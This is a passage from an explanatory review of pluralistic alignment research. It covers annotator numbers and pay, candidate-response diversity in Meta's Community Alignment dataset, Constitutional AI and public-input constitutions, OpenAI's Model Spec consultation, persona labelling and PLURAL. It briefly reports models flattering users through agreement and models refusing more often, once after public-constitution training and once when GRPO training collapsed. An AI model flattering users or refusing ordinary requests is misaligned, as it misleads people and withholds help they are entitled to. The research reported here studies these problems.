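These rates could be too optimistic, because the team searched for papers that mention annotation prominently. Researchers may also have taken steps that they didn't report. Kunilovskaya and colleagues want papers on subjective tasks to report annotators' age, gender, nationality and political orientation where relevant, but they warn against collecting sensitive data that a project doesn't need.

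### How many people should label each item

Recent research on repeated labelling mostly concerns test data, which developers use to compare models, rather than training data. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found that even five to ten responses per item were too few for many common measures. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) then looked for the best way to divide a fixed number of labels between more items and more raters per item. They simulated two models, one that answered as people do and one with added errors, and checked when a statistical test could tell them apart.

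For every dataset, at least one measure needed no more than 1,000 labels in total, and the smallest sufficient set almost always had more than ten raters per item. The best balance between items and raters depended on the measure. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) explains that more items help when a test only checks whether a model matches the majority, while more raters help when it compares the whole range of opinion.

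The earlier simulations treated each rating as if it came from a different person. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, accounted for each person rating many items and bringing the same habits to all of them. On a measure that compares label distributions, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 for the DICES conversations and from 9 to 20 for a set of social media comments.

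A test with 1,000 labels and 100 raters per item contains only ten conversations, too few to cover what people ask a chatbot. The researchers also simulated large errors, changing 30% of the worse model's responses at random. When they changed 20% instead, the DICES test needed 2,500 labels. They left for future work the question of how much data is needed to compare demographic groups.

A 2014 study cited by Homan and colleagues suggested that, for training data, labelling more items once is worth more than labelling fewer items repeatedly. The study was not designed to preserve minority views, but a developer could compromise by collecting single labels from a varied pool for most of the training data, and many labels per item for a smaller set that shows where groups disagree.

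PRISM gives a rough idea of the cost. It paid 1,500 participants £9 an hour for about 70 minutes each, which came to about £15,750 before platform fees, or 23 pence per score. At that rate, three ratings for each of 1,000 answers would cost about £690, and ten ratings of each answer from each of five groups would cost £11,500. PRISM's raters were members of the public judging short answers, and specialists cost far more. Kunilovskaya and colleagues estimate that checking their language model against expert labels for 72 annotation tasks cost €6,300 in staff time. STELA paid its participants $75 an hour, or $6,600 in total, not counting its moderator and experts.

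Low pay can make a recruited pool less representative, because people who can earn more elsewhere or have little spare time may drop out. Díaz and colleagues cite surveys in which crowdworkers earned a median of about $2 an hour, and another in which they spent 18 unpaid minutes, partly searching for tasks, for every paid hour. With that much unpaid time, PRISM's £9 an hour would amount to about £6.90 per hour worked.

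## Do the answers on offer limit what annotators can express?

A carefully recruited pool of annotators can still produce one-sided preference data if the candidate responses are all alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, released by Meta researchers in 2025 and published at ICLR in 2026, gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, while others would want a secular one saying that healing takes time. If the model offers only secular replies, no annotator can show a preference for a religious one.

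Suppose half the annotators would have liked a religious reply but are shown four secular ones. They pick the warmest or the clearest, as the other annotators do. The resulting comparisons look the same as those from an entirely secular pool, so no later weighting or merging can recover the difference. The comparisons also contain no evidence about religious replies, so a reward model trained on them can only score such replies by extrapolating from other features.

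### What people chose and what models wrote

To find out how common this problem is, the Meta team compared people's choices with models' answers to the same everyday requests, such as advice on talking to one's mother or a headline for a travel blog. They used two dimensions that political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (religion, family, deference to authority) to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (such as individual autonomy, tolerance and environmental protection).

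The polling firm YouGov recruited 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 prompts, each with four answers. Three answers were hand-picked to represent the two ends of a value dimension and a balanced position, and the fourth was the default answer of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. The team scored a secular-rational or self-expression choice as 1, a balanced one as 0.5, and a traditional or survival one as 0, then averaged each person's scores on each dimension.

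People differed widely within each country, but the five countries looked much alike. The 21 models, all from early 2025 or before, did not show the same spread. In English, almost all their average scores leaned towards both secular-rational and self-expression values. They leaned the same way, but less strongly, in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

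According to the paper, the models' English answers matched only 41% of human preference scores. This figure is the share of people who scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions. It does not measure how many people would be satisfied with the models' answers.

Participants chose the default answer 61% of the time in the United States, about half the time in Italy and France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, all above the 25% that random choice would give. The main analysis left these choices out because the default usually leaned towards secular or self-expression values, which gave that side two options. Including them shifted people's scores towards self-expression, but the scores stayed balanced between traditional and secular values.

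Leaving them out also makes individual scores noisy. About 14 of each person's 20 prompts concerned the two dimensions, roughly seven each if evenly split. For a typical American, only about three of those seven choices would count. Someone who picked at random three times among the hand-picked answers would have a 37% chance of appearing to lean traditional and the same chance of appearing to lean secular. Some of the measured variety is therefore probably chance. The survey is better evidence that many people sometimes choose traditional answers than that 59% of people hold values the models ignore.

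### Four answers with the same values

Annotators usually compare at most four answers, which developers generate independently. Averaged across models, only 15% of sets of four answers to the survey's prompts contained a traditional answer, and 30% contained a survival answer.

If a model gives a traditional answer with probability p, the chance that four independent answers include one is

1 − (1 − p)⁴

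A result of 15% implies that p is about 4%. At that rate, a developer would need about 23 answers per prompt, more than any annotator would read, to have a 60% chance of including a traditional one. The number would be higher if some prompts almost never produce a traditional answer.

Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not reliably help. The wording varied more, but the values expressed often stayed the same. When the team asked GPT-4o four times to respond to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", every answer began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind.

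Fine-tuning seems to cause much of this sameness. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), a research review, reports that studies most consistently identify post-training, the stage that includes fine-tuning, as the main cause of narrower output. It also cites evidence that training on model-written text makes the narrowing worse. Developers who take candidate responses from an already fine-tuned model may therefore carry the narrowness of one round of annotation into the next.

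### Asking for answers that differ

To address this, the Meta team used negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They gave one model a short instruction to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values". The instruction named no particular values, but the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%.

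For the procrastination prompt, GPT-4o now generated one answer that suggested spending just five minutes on the task and another that described slowing down for a conversation as valuable in itself. Annotators who value hard work could choose a different answer from those who value rest.

GPT-4o produced the coverage figures by classifying whether each answer leaned one way or the other, and it was right on 80% to 91% of hand-labelled examples. Errors of that size make small differences unreliable but could hardly explain a fourfold increase. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin and Fokkens, 2025) also found that asking for several answers in one pass gave more variety than sampling them independently, at comparable quality. However, it measured variety in wording and in the model's computation, not in values.

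### Can a model learn the missing values?

The team then tested whether more varied candidates change what a model learns. They used the opening prompts from PRISM, which is a demanding test because its participants were recruited broadly, and prepared three versions of the candidate responses: four independent answers from Llama-3.3-70B, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and four negatively correlated answers from Llama-3.3-70B.

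GPT-4o assigned the preferences instead of people. For each of the four values, it chose the answer in each set that best expressed it. The team then adapted two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, using four methods: ten examples in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO. GPT-4o compared each adapted model's answers with the original model's on 608 new prompts. A win rate of 50% means the adapted model expressed the target value no better than the original. The table gives the win rates for the smaller model after supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

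| Target value | Independent answers, one model | PRISM's answers, 21 models | Negatively correlated answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Across all fine-tuning methods and both models, win rates with the first two kinds of candidate answers ranged from 43% to 68%, mostly close to chance. Negatively correlated answers raised win rates to between 64% and 96% for three of the values, in line with the paper's summary of "around 70-90%". For secular-rational values, they reached only 55% to 70%. The original models already leaned secular, which left less to gain, but they also leaned towards self-expression and improved much more on that value.

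Adding models helped far less than asking one model for varied answers. When four answers express the same values, the judge has to break a tie, and its choice contains no information about the value the model is supposed to learn. Twenty-one models that answer similarly still produce many such ties.

DPO gives the cleanest comparison. With GRPO, training on the ordinary candidates often collapsed into refusals unless the team increased the penalty for diverging from the original model. That penalty also limits how much a model can learn. Showing examples in the prompt generally worked less well than fine-tuning, and in one of the eight tests of this method, the negatively correlated answers did worse than PRISM's.

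Using GPT-4o both to assign preferences and to score the results makes sense for this question. A model trained on GPT-4o's choices should move towards what GPT-4o labels "traditional", even if that label is a little odd. But the experiment shows only that a model can learn a value when the candidates differ on it. Each model was trained as if all annotators shared one value, so the experiment involved no conflict between groups. It also did not test whether the resulting model treats people more fairly. A model trained only towards traditional values could serve secular users worse than the original did.

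### The Community Alignment dataset

Meta then used negatively correlated sampling to collect judgements from real people. The published version of *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes the resulting Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries as the survey. Of the comparisons, 66% are in languages other than English. The median annotator made 67, versus 19 in PRISM.

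At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can apply the merging methods that need several labels per item. Annotators also explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. Their instructions were to rely on their own opinion and ignore what the company might value, which makes this descriptive annotation.

In the first round of each conversation, annotators chose among three negatively correlated answers and a default one. In later rounds, all four were negatively correlated. Every answer came from Llama-3.3-70B, so the range of views still depends on what one model writes when prompted for diverse values. Negatively correlated answers don't help an annotator whose view the model never produces. In a small study before the survey, the team let about 200 people per country write the reply they wanted if none of the options suited them. This takes people more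 time but doesn't depend on a model producing their view.

The choice of prompts also limits what annotators can express. Annotators wrote some prompts themselves, and the instructions encouraged them to raise something that reflected their values. But the team generated the shared prompts, which have many annotators each, with instructions to avoid politics, hate speech, health and human rights, among other subjects. The shared prompts therefore leave out several of the topics on which groups are most likely to disagree.

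Recruitment also fell short of the targets, despite pay of $28 to $90 an hour. In India, 69% of annotators were men and about four in five had completed post-secondary education. People over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. All annotators had to read instructions in English, so people who speak no English are missing even from the Hindi, French, Italian and Portuguese data. The team ran a second recruitment wave and identified a subset of 2,215 people roughly balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education.

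### What later studies found

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used the dataset to study whether annotators teach models to flatter. It compared the dataset with Anthropic's 2022 preference data and with votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models' answers. A language model graded how much each answer agreed with the user. The table shows how the preferred answer compared with the rejected one.

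| Dataset | Agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The many ties in Community Alignment don't fully explain its smaller gap. With ties excluded, its annotators chose the more agreeable answer about 52% of the time, compared with 59% in each of the other datasets. When users made moral or interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement by 23.4 percentage points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable answer.

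Bhattacharjee and colleagues, three of whom also worked on Community Alignment, suggest that representative annotator pools and more varied candidate responses may reduce the pressure to agree. The datasets differ in their annotators, prompts, instructions and responses, so the comparison cannot show which of these mattered.

Two other teams trained models to reflect particular countries. In *PALMs*, Dey, Joshi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a separate 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each country's part of the dataset, translated into English. They scored how well the models reproduced survey answers and cultural norms, with 1 as a perfect match. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO raised the scores from 0.47–0.52 to 0.59–0.68, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, without this training, did better in Brazil, France and Italy. The Llama models beat it in all five countries only after the team added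 machine-written explanations of why a person might have made each choice.

Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, are more critical of Community Alignment. They object that it covers too few non-Western countries (they count three, though only Brazil and India could qualify) and records preferences between generic chatbot answers instead of the values behind those preferences. After they trained models on it with DPO, the models' answers matched published cultural profiles moderately better for India but no better for Brazil.

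The dataset may be poorly suited to teaching what this test measures. The test's target is a national average, but Meta's survey found that preferences on everyday prompts varied much more within countries than between them.

Their alternative, PLURAL, starts from people's answers to an international values survey. A language model turns these into dilemmas, each with two replies, one that fits the respondent's values and one that opposes them, so each pair differs in values by design. Evaluators in India compared a model trained on PLURAL with one trained on Community Alignment, and 62% of the time they judged the PLURAL model's answers more typical of their country's values. Evaluators in Brazil did so 52% of the time, which is close to chance.

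Agarwal and colleagues found that their country-specific models, fine-tuned with DPO, preserved only about 18% of the variation between the countries' cultural profiles, even though the response pairs were built to differ. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data preserved 30%, so at least part of the loss came from DPO rather than the candidate responses.

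## Can written principles or AI labellers replace diverse annotators?

Agarwal and colleagues produced PLURAL's pairs of answers without paying anyone to compare them. Large developers also get many of their labels from models, which are usually faster and cheaper than people. If those labels could represent the views of many groups, developers would have less reason to recruit annotators from each group.

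### How a model labels by written principles

Anthropic introduced the best-known method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. Developers write a constitution, a list of principles phrased as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." The model first criticises and rewrites its own answers using the principles, and the developers fine-tune it on the rewritten versions. It then generates pairs of answers to new prompts. For each pair, a labelling model picks the answer that better fits a principle drawn at random from the list. The developers then train a reward model on these preferences.

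A principle's influence depends on how often it is drawn and how often it is relevant. Suppose one of 50 principles concerns people with disabilities, and one prompt in 100 does too. The principle will be drawn for a relevant prompt in about two of every 10,000 comparisons. Broader principles, such as being respectful, may favour some of the same answers, but a group's particular needs can appear in the constitution and still have little effect on the model.

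*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that written principles are easier for the public to understand and debate than the opaque choices of crowdworkers. People who find nothing in a constitution about their dialect or religion can point out the omission. But a constitution contains only what its few authors included, so it can miss concerns that a varied group of annotators would have raised. Inclusion then depends mainly on who those authors are and whom they consult.

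The labelling model also has to interpret the principles, and when they conflict it has the same discretion as a human annotator. *C3AI* (2025) cites research in which a few general principles were enough to make a model fairly harmless, but specific ones gave better control over the details of its behaviour. It also notes that earlier work had not investigated how closely a model follows individual principles in its constitution.

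### A constitution based on public votes

Asking the public is one way to widen the authorship of written principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project recruited 1,002 US adults, matched to the population by age, gender, income and region. The survey company's tools did not let them balance the sample by race. The researchers excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because such people had struggled with the task in a pilot.

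Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's short statements. They could agree, disagree or pass, and could add their own statements after voting on at least 30. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples. Participants submitted 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests that training could not fulfil, which left 275 statements.

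The researchers did not simply keep the most popular statements. Software sorted participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns, one nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement s then received a score for "group-aware consensus":

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

The cut-off was about 0.72. Suppose 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agree with a statement. About 79% of all participants support it, but its score is 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475, so it fails. This scoring gives the smaller opinion group considerable power to block a statement, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule.

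This scoring method protects a community much less if it is too small to form its own opinion group. If such a community makes up 3% of participants and all of its members reject a statement that everyone else supports, the statement still scores above 0.9. A principle that matters only to that community could also fail if most other participants choose "pass", because a pass does not count as agreement.

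Voters mostly agreed with each other, with a median gap of 75 percentage points between the shares agreeing and disagreeing with a statement. The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, keeping 95 distinct ideas to match the number in Anthropic's own constitution. About half the concepts in the two documents overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

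Huang and colleagues then trained one model on each constitution, keeping everything else the same. Both models also learned helpfulness from the same human comparisons, so the principles replaced only part of the annotators' work.

The team measured stereotyping with BBQ, a set of questions about ambiguous situations. For example, a question might be which of two people in a phone shop, one young and one old, was bad with technology. The unbiased answer is that there is not enough information to tell. The model trained on the public constitution was less biased than the other model on all nine social dimensions tested, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability.

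The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that public participation caused the improvement, because the experiment isolates only the effect of the constitution's content. Anthropic's staff might have achieved the same result by adding a few principles about impartiality and disability themselves. A model told to be impartial may also be more likely to say that it cannot tell, which is the right answer to an ambiguous BBQ question.

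Results on political opinions are compatible with that explanation. With the public constitution, the model's answers matched the opinions of every political group less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points, which Huang and colleagues attribute to more frequent refusals to give an opinion. Public input was followed by less stereotyping but not by better representation of people's political views.

The two models performed almost equally on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and raters found them about equally helpful. Raters slightly preferred the model trained on Anthropic's constitution for harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. The researchers did not ask the public how to balance conflicting principles and left those trade-offs to the model.

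### Public views on OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI tried a different approach with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a later exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their views in their own language.

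Participants judged examples instead of reading the Spec. Each person ranked four answers for each of 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. Three of the answers were written to represent different opinions, and GPT-4o supplied the fourth. This gave participants a wider range of answers than four ordinary ones from a single model would have. GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same answers according to the Spec.

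People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret as support for the Spec. If it measures agreement on pairs of answers, random rankings would agree half the time. It should also be compared with how often participants agreed with each other, since no document can match all of them when they disagree. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had previously been trained on human preference data, so it may have agreed with participants partly because of that training rather than the Spec.

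To find changes that would address the disagreements, OpenAI had a researcher read the responses and had a model propose and test amendments. Some proposals then went through internal review. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a software vendor's summary, lists the main outcomes. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a general audience. It refused to allow more political content tailored to particular people, despite considerable support from participants, because of the risk of large-scale targeted persuasion. It postponed a decision on erotica for consenting adults.

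There may be good reasons for those refusals. Participants judged single conversations and were not asked what would happen if millions of people used the same feature. But OpenAI decided which disagreements would change the document, and wrote that changes to the highest-ranking rules were less likely to be adopted. It did not check the final proposals with participants. The exercise also focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements to future research, so it offered little to people with minority views. OpenAI measured agreement with the Spec but did not measure whether the changes made its models less biased.

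OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is investing in public feedback mechanisms, including collective alignment. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values, including honesty and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, while developers and users direct the model within them. Under this arrangement, public input can inform the boundaries, but OpenAI still decides what they are.

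Whoever writes such a document also decides what counts as a value. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that the revision cut back guidance on loving humanity and being curious, which OpenAI treated as matters of style, and objects that loving humanity is not a style.

### Whose views a labelling model reflects

A model that applies written principles may favour some groups' views, no matter who wrote the principles. In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) tested for this bias in three models released in 2024 (GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash). The models labelled texts from four datasets for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness, using three prompts for each dataset. The team compared about 75,000 model labels with those of individual annotators whose gender, education and,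 in three of the datasets, race were known.

The models did not consistently favour any group. They agreed more often with White annotators on offensiveness and politeness, but with non-White annotators on one of the toxicity datasets. The estimated probabilities of agreeing with different groups ranged only from 0.46 to 0.55. Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern when models label data.

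That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A model's agreement rates with two groups cannot differ much if the groups label similarly. If 55% of one group and 45% of another call a text toxic, a model that always matches the first group's majority will agree with 55% of the first group and 45% of the second. The study also combined all non-White annotators into one category, which could hide opposite effects for different ethnic groups.

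Disagreement among people was by far the strongest predictor of a model's agreement with them. Any single label for a divisive text contradicts some annotators, so even a model with no demographic bias can lose minority views, as a majority vote does. The choice of model and prompt also affected agreement. A developer who uses one model and one prompt for a whole dataset will repeat any slight bias throughout it, whereas the individual habits of many annotators would partly cancel out.

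### Asking a model to answer as someone else

A developer could try to restore the missing variety through persona prompting, which means prompting the model to label as a particular kind of person would, such as a woman in her sixties without a degree. This would be a cheap way to include groups who rarely do annotation work, provided that the model could predict how their judgements differed.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether training could give a model that knowledge. They combined five datasets, totalling 147,648 labels from 2,614 people in the United States, that covered intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict each person's label from one of four inputs: the text alone; the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education; the text with the annotator's ID number; or all of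 these together.

Demographic details slightly improved the model's predictions of how annotators in its training data would label new texts. Each annotator's identification number improved them much more, and adding demographic details to the number made no substantial difference. For annotators who were not in the training data, demographic details gave almost no advantage over the text alone.

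The model had used those details to learn the habits of particular people rather than how members of a group tend to label. The improvement came mostly from annotators whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data. If only one person is an Asian man in his early sixties without a degree, that description identifies him as well as an ID number does. There was no consistent improvement for combinations that many people shared.

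This extends the earlier finding about the ecological fallacy to larger models and to combinations of characteristics. The cause may be the weak link between demographics and labels more than a weakness of the model, since even a better model cannot extract information that a demographic profile does not contain. The researchers cite work in which annotators' characteristics explained less than 10% of the variation in several datasets.

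The study predicted individuals' answers, and a model might still do better at estimating how a group's answers are distributed. But persona prompting can make a group look more uniform than it is. If 60% of older women would find a comment offensive, a model that always gives the most likely answer will label it offensive for every simulated older woman, leaving out the view of the other 40%. Orlikowski and colleagues cite earlier research in which chat models given a demographic profile concentrated heavily on a single answer.

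Models that received identification numbers came closer to the real spread of labels on contested texts. However, this approach requires real labels from the people being modelled, about 56 per person on average across the five datasets. Simulation can extend a diverse pool's labels to more texts, but these results give little reason to think it can replace the pool.

### Turning survey answers into training data

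PLURAL gives the model a real person's answers about what they value, which are more informative than a demographic profile. Its source, the Integrated Values Survey, contains responses from 156,658 people in 92 countries. Trained interviewers questioned nationally representative samples face to face, so the survey reached people who would not sign up to an online labelling platform.

Agarwal and colleagues kept 41 groups of questions about how people ought to live or what society should do. They left out questions about personal habits or about how the world is, such as whether elections are fair. They selected 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching the national sample by sex, age and education. A language model used each person's profile and answers to write dilemmas and paired replies, and a second step expanded the replies into the style of a chatbot. This produced about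 500,000 preference pairs, all in English.

The conversion preserved much of the information in the survey. Across five countries, a simple classifier identified a respondent's country 89% of the time from the original answers and 78% of the time from the generated pairs, compared with 20% for guessing. Differences between people within each country also remained similar.

The researchers then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for each of the five countries with DPO. They tested it on 900 dilemmas based on GLOBE, a separate study of national cultures. GPT-5 Mini scored the answers from 1 to 7 on nine dimensions, such as assertiveness and planning for the future. The measure of error was the average distance from the country's own scores:

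error = (1/9) × Σ |model's score − country's score|

Training reduced this error by between 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India. Just telling the model which country the user came from reduced it by 1.4% to 6.3%, and none of those changes was statistically significant.

A further test for India used the same process to generate training data from either survey answers or invented personas. With equal numbers of training examples, the persona data reduced the error by 7.0% and the survey data by 18.1%. Real answers seem to contain information about values that a model does not reliably produce from a description of a person.

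The team also recruited 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan for blind comparisons of the models' answers. Of these, 104 compared PLURAL's models with the untrained one, and the rest compared them with models trained on Community Alignment. Evaluators chose the PLURAL model's answer over the untrained model's as more typical of their country's values 72% of the time in India and 71% in Japan. They did so 58% of the time in Brazil, which was not significantly better than chance.

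These percentages probably overstate the difference in everyday use, because the researchers selected the 36 dilemmas on which the models' scores differed most. Evaluators were also disproportionately young and male. More importantly, they judged which answer was typical, not which one they would want. An answer that exaggerates a national stereotype could be judged typical and still annoy many of the people it is supposed to represent.

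The GLOBE scores came from middle managers, and even a perfect national average would describe many residents badly. If 60% of a country's people think men should have priority for scarce jobs, a model tuned to the national position might express that view to the 40% who reject it, including women looking for work. PLURAL deliberately includes such views when respondents held them. Agarwal and colleagues found that training barely changed the models' scores on gender equality, perhaps because earlier safety training limited the change. They leave open whether matching a country's views on gender equality more closely would be faithful representation or harmful bias.

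### Cost, coverage and stereotyping

The three approaches save money in different ways. The table compares how much human work each one requires and how each can fail to capture differences within a group.

| Approach | New human input | Coverage | Main way of flattening views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public input on principles | 38,252 votes for the public constitution; 5 to 20 prompts ranked by each of about 1,000 people for OpenAI | US adults in one case, English readers in 19 countries in the other | Keeps mainly what most participants share |
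| Simulated annotators | None for a persona; dozens of labels per person for better predictions | Any group a developer can describe, but with little evidence of accuracy | Gives people with the same profile the same answer |
| Data from value surveys | None beyond the existing survey | 20 countries, with survey data for 92 | Pulls a country's model towards a national average |

Public input has a fixed cost because a constitution, once written, can guide any number of labels. Personas cost the least but have the weakest supporting evidence. Surveys reach the most varied people, but their questions cover family, work and politics, not how a chatbot should answer. PLURAL's individual profiles could also support models for smaller groups or single users, which would reduce the flattening but require more information about each user.

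Developers can also combine model labels with human ones, using people for the comparisons they are most likely to disagree on. Suppose a fifth of 10,000 comparisons are contested. If five people judged each of those 2,000 and a model labelled the rest, the developer would need 10,000 human labels, the same number as if one person judged every comparison. But contested comparisons are hard to identify in advance. The reward models designed to detect disagreement were only moderately better than chance, so a developer would still need several people to label a random sample of the supposedly clear cases.

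## Whose judgement should count, and on what ground?

Whether a developer can leave a comparison to a model, a specialist or a single annotator depends on what the label is for. Coyne distinguishes three purposes. On the extension account, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to judge. On the evidence account, they supply information the designers lack, either about a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or about what a community believes. On the authority account, they decide on the public's behalf.

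The accounts differ most clearly when designers disagree with their annotators. If annotators extend the designers' judgement, designers can freely overrule them. If annotators provide evidence, designers would be irrational to ignore good evidence from them, though better evidence can outweigh it. If annotators have authority, their decision gives designers a reason to act because of who made it, even if the designers think it wrong. A lone annotator has no such authority, but Coyne suggests that a group could acquire it, as a kind of "mini-legislature", if its members represent the population and the developer consents to their role.

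| Account | Who should label | Example of a question | Suitable checks | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Designers' own labels; agreement between annotators | Usually a single label |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement between annotators | Usually a single label |
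| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or people who know the community's views | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither of the above | The share giving each answer |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither of the above | A fair rule, which needs a moral argument |

Prescriptive guidelines suit the extension account. Descriptive annotation suits the evidence account when the evidence is about a community, but asking people for their own opinions does not give them authority. Coyne places InstructGPT under extension because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Anthropic's 2022 project comes under evidence because it relied more on annotators' independent judgement. Jury learning comes under authority.

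Some grounds for counting annotators' judgements are incompatible. A developer that removes annotators for disagreeing with the designers cannot also present its remaining annotators as representatives of the public. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are ordinary citizens picked at random.

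Vague instructions can mix the accounts by accident. InstructGPT's annotators had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", a requirement that leaves open whether they should apply company policy, community standards or their own standards. Coyne suspects that such instructions partly explain the low agreement in many projects.

### One joke, three results

Suppose a chatbot tells a joke about a religion's fasting rules, and a representative sample of 100 annotators judges whether the joke is offensive. Eight of the ten annotators who belong to the religion say it is, as do 18 of the other 90, for a total of 26.

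On the extension account, the answer depends on the company's policy. If the policy allows jokes about religious practices but not about believers, and the designers consider this one a joke about a practice, then the 26 annotators made an error. The developer should clarify the guidelines and record the joke as inoffensive.

If the labels are evidence about the community's standards, the 26% is the result the developer wanted. Nobody in the minority made a mistake, and pressing the annotators to agree would destroy the information. But the developer still has to decide which community matters, because the share is 80% among members of the religion. That 80% comes from only ten people, which is too few for a good estimate. The joke may also raise a factual question, such as whether it repeats an old slander against the group, and a single annotator who recognises the slander could be right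 about that even if the other 99 disagree.

On the authority account, the annotators should vote on whether the chatbot may tell the joke. Someone can find a joke offensive without wanting to ban it, so the 26 labels are not votes for a ban. Even if all 26 annotators did vote for one, a majority rule would allow the joke. Losing that vote would not mean they were wrong. Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to justify when the losers on one issue can win on others. Members of a small religion might lose every vote about their religion.

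### Reasons to keep disagreement

Xu and colleagues argue that developers should treat variation between annotators as an end in itself, or *Selbstzweck*, and not merely as a signal that improves a model. They exclude careless labels and misunderstandings from this. In one of their examples, 100 annotators judged whether a statement that technological advances generally come in waves implies that advances in electronics do. Eighty-two said that it does, 17 were neutral and one saw a contradiction. The annotators differed over how "electronics" relates to "technological advances", which better training would not necessarily settle.

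Much of their argument, however, concerns consequences. They point out that language models can influence users' decisions and political beliefs on a large scale, so false consensus in the training data could affect public life. That makes disagreement useful, but not valuable in itself. Suppose a developer could predict everyone's judgement perfectly without asking anyone. If it would still be wrong not to ask, the reason can't be that asking provides better information.

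Justice is one possible ground. Kirk and colleagues designed PRISM partly on the view that actively helping to shape a technology can be a matter of justice. This is a stronger basis for claiming intrinsic value, but the value lies in being heard rather than in disagreement itself. On this view, nothing of value would be lost if people were heard fairly and then came to agree.

In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) defend disagreement mainly on practical grounds, because it helps people find out what is true. People from different backgrounds bring different knowledge, and those who expect to be challenged prepare better and share more of what they know. Opponents also demand reasons from each other. Learning that well-informed people disagree is itself a reason to be less confident. Fazelpour and Fleisher also say that a sound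 process, which brings hidden assumptions into the open, is valuable in its own right.

These benefits extend to tasks with right answers. In one of Fazelpour and Fleisher's examples, an evaluator notices a privacy risk that her colleagues miss, because she knows of other datasets that someone could combine with the model's output. A majority vote would discard her warning as an outlier. They therefore recommend collecting annotators' reasons and letting annotators respond to one another. This would help with evidence about facts, but it could distort evidence about a community's views, since people who have debated a joke no longer represent those who have not.

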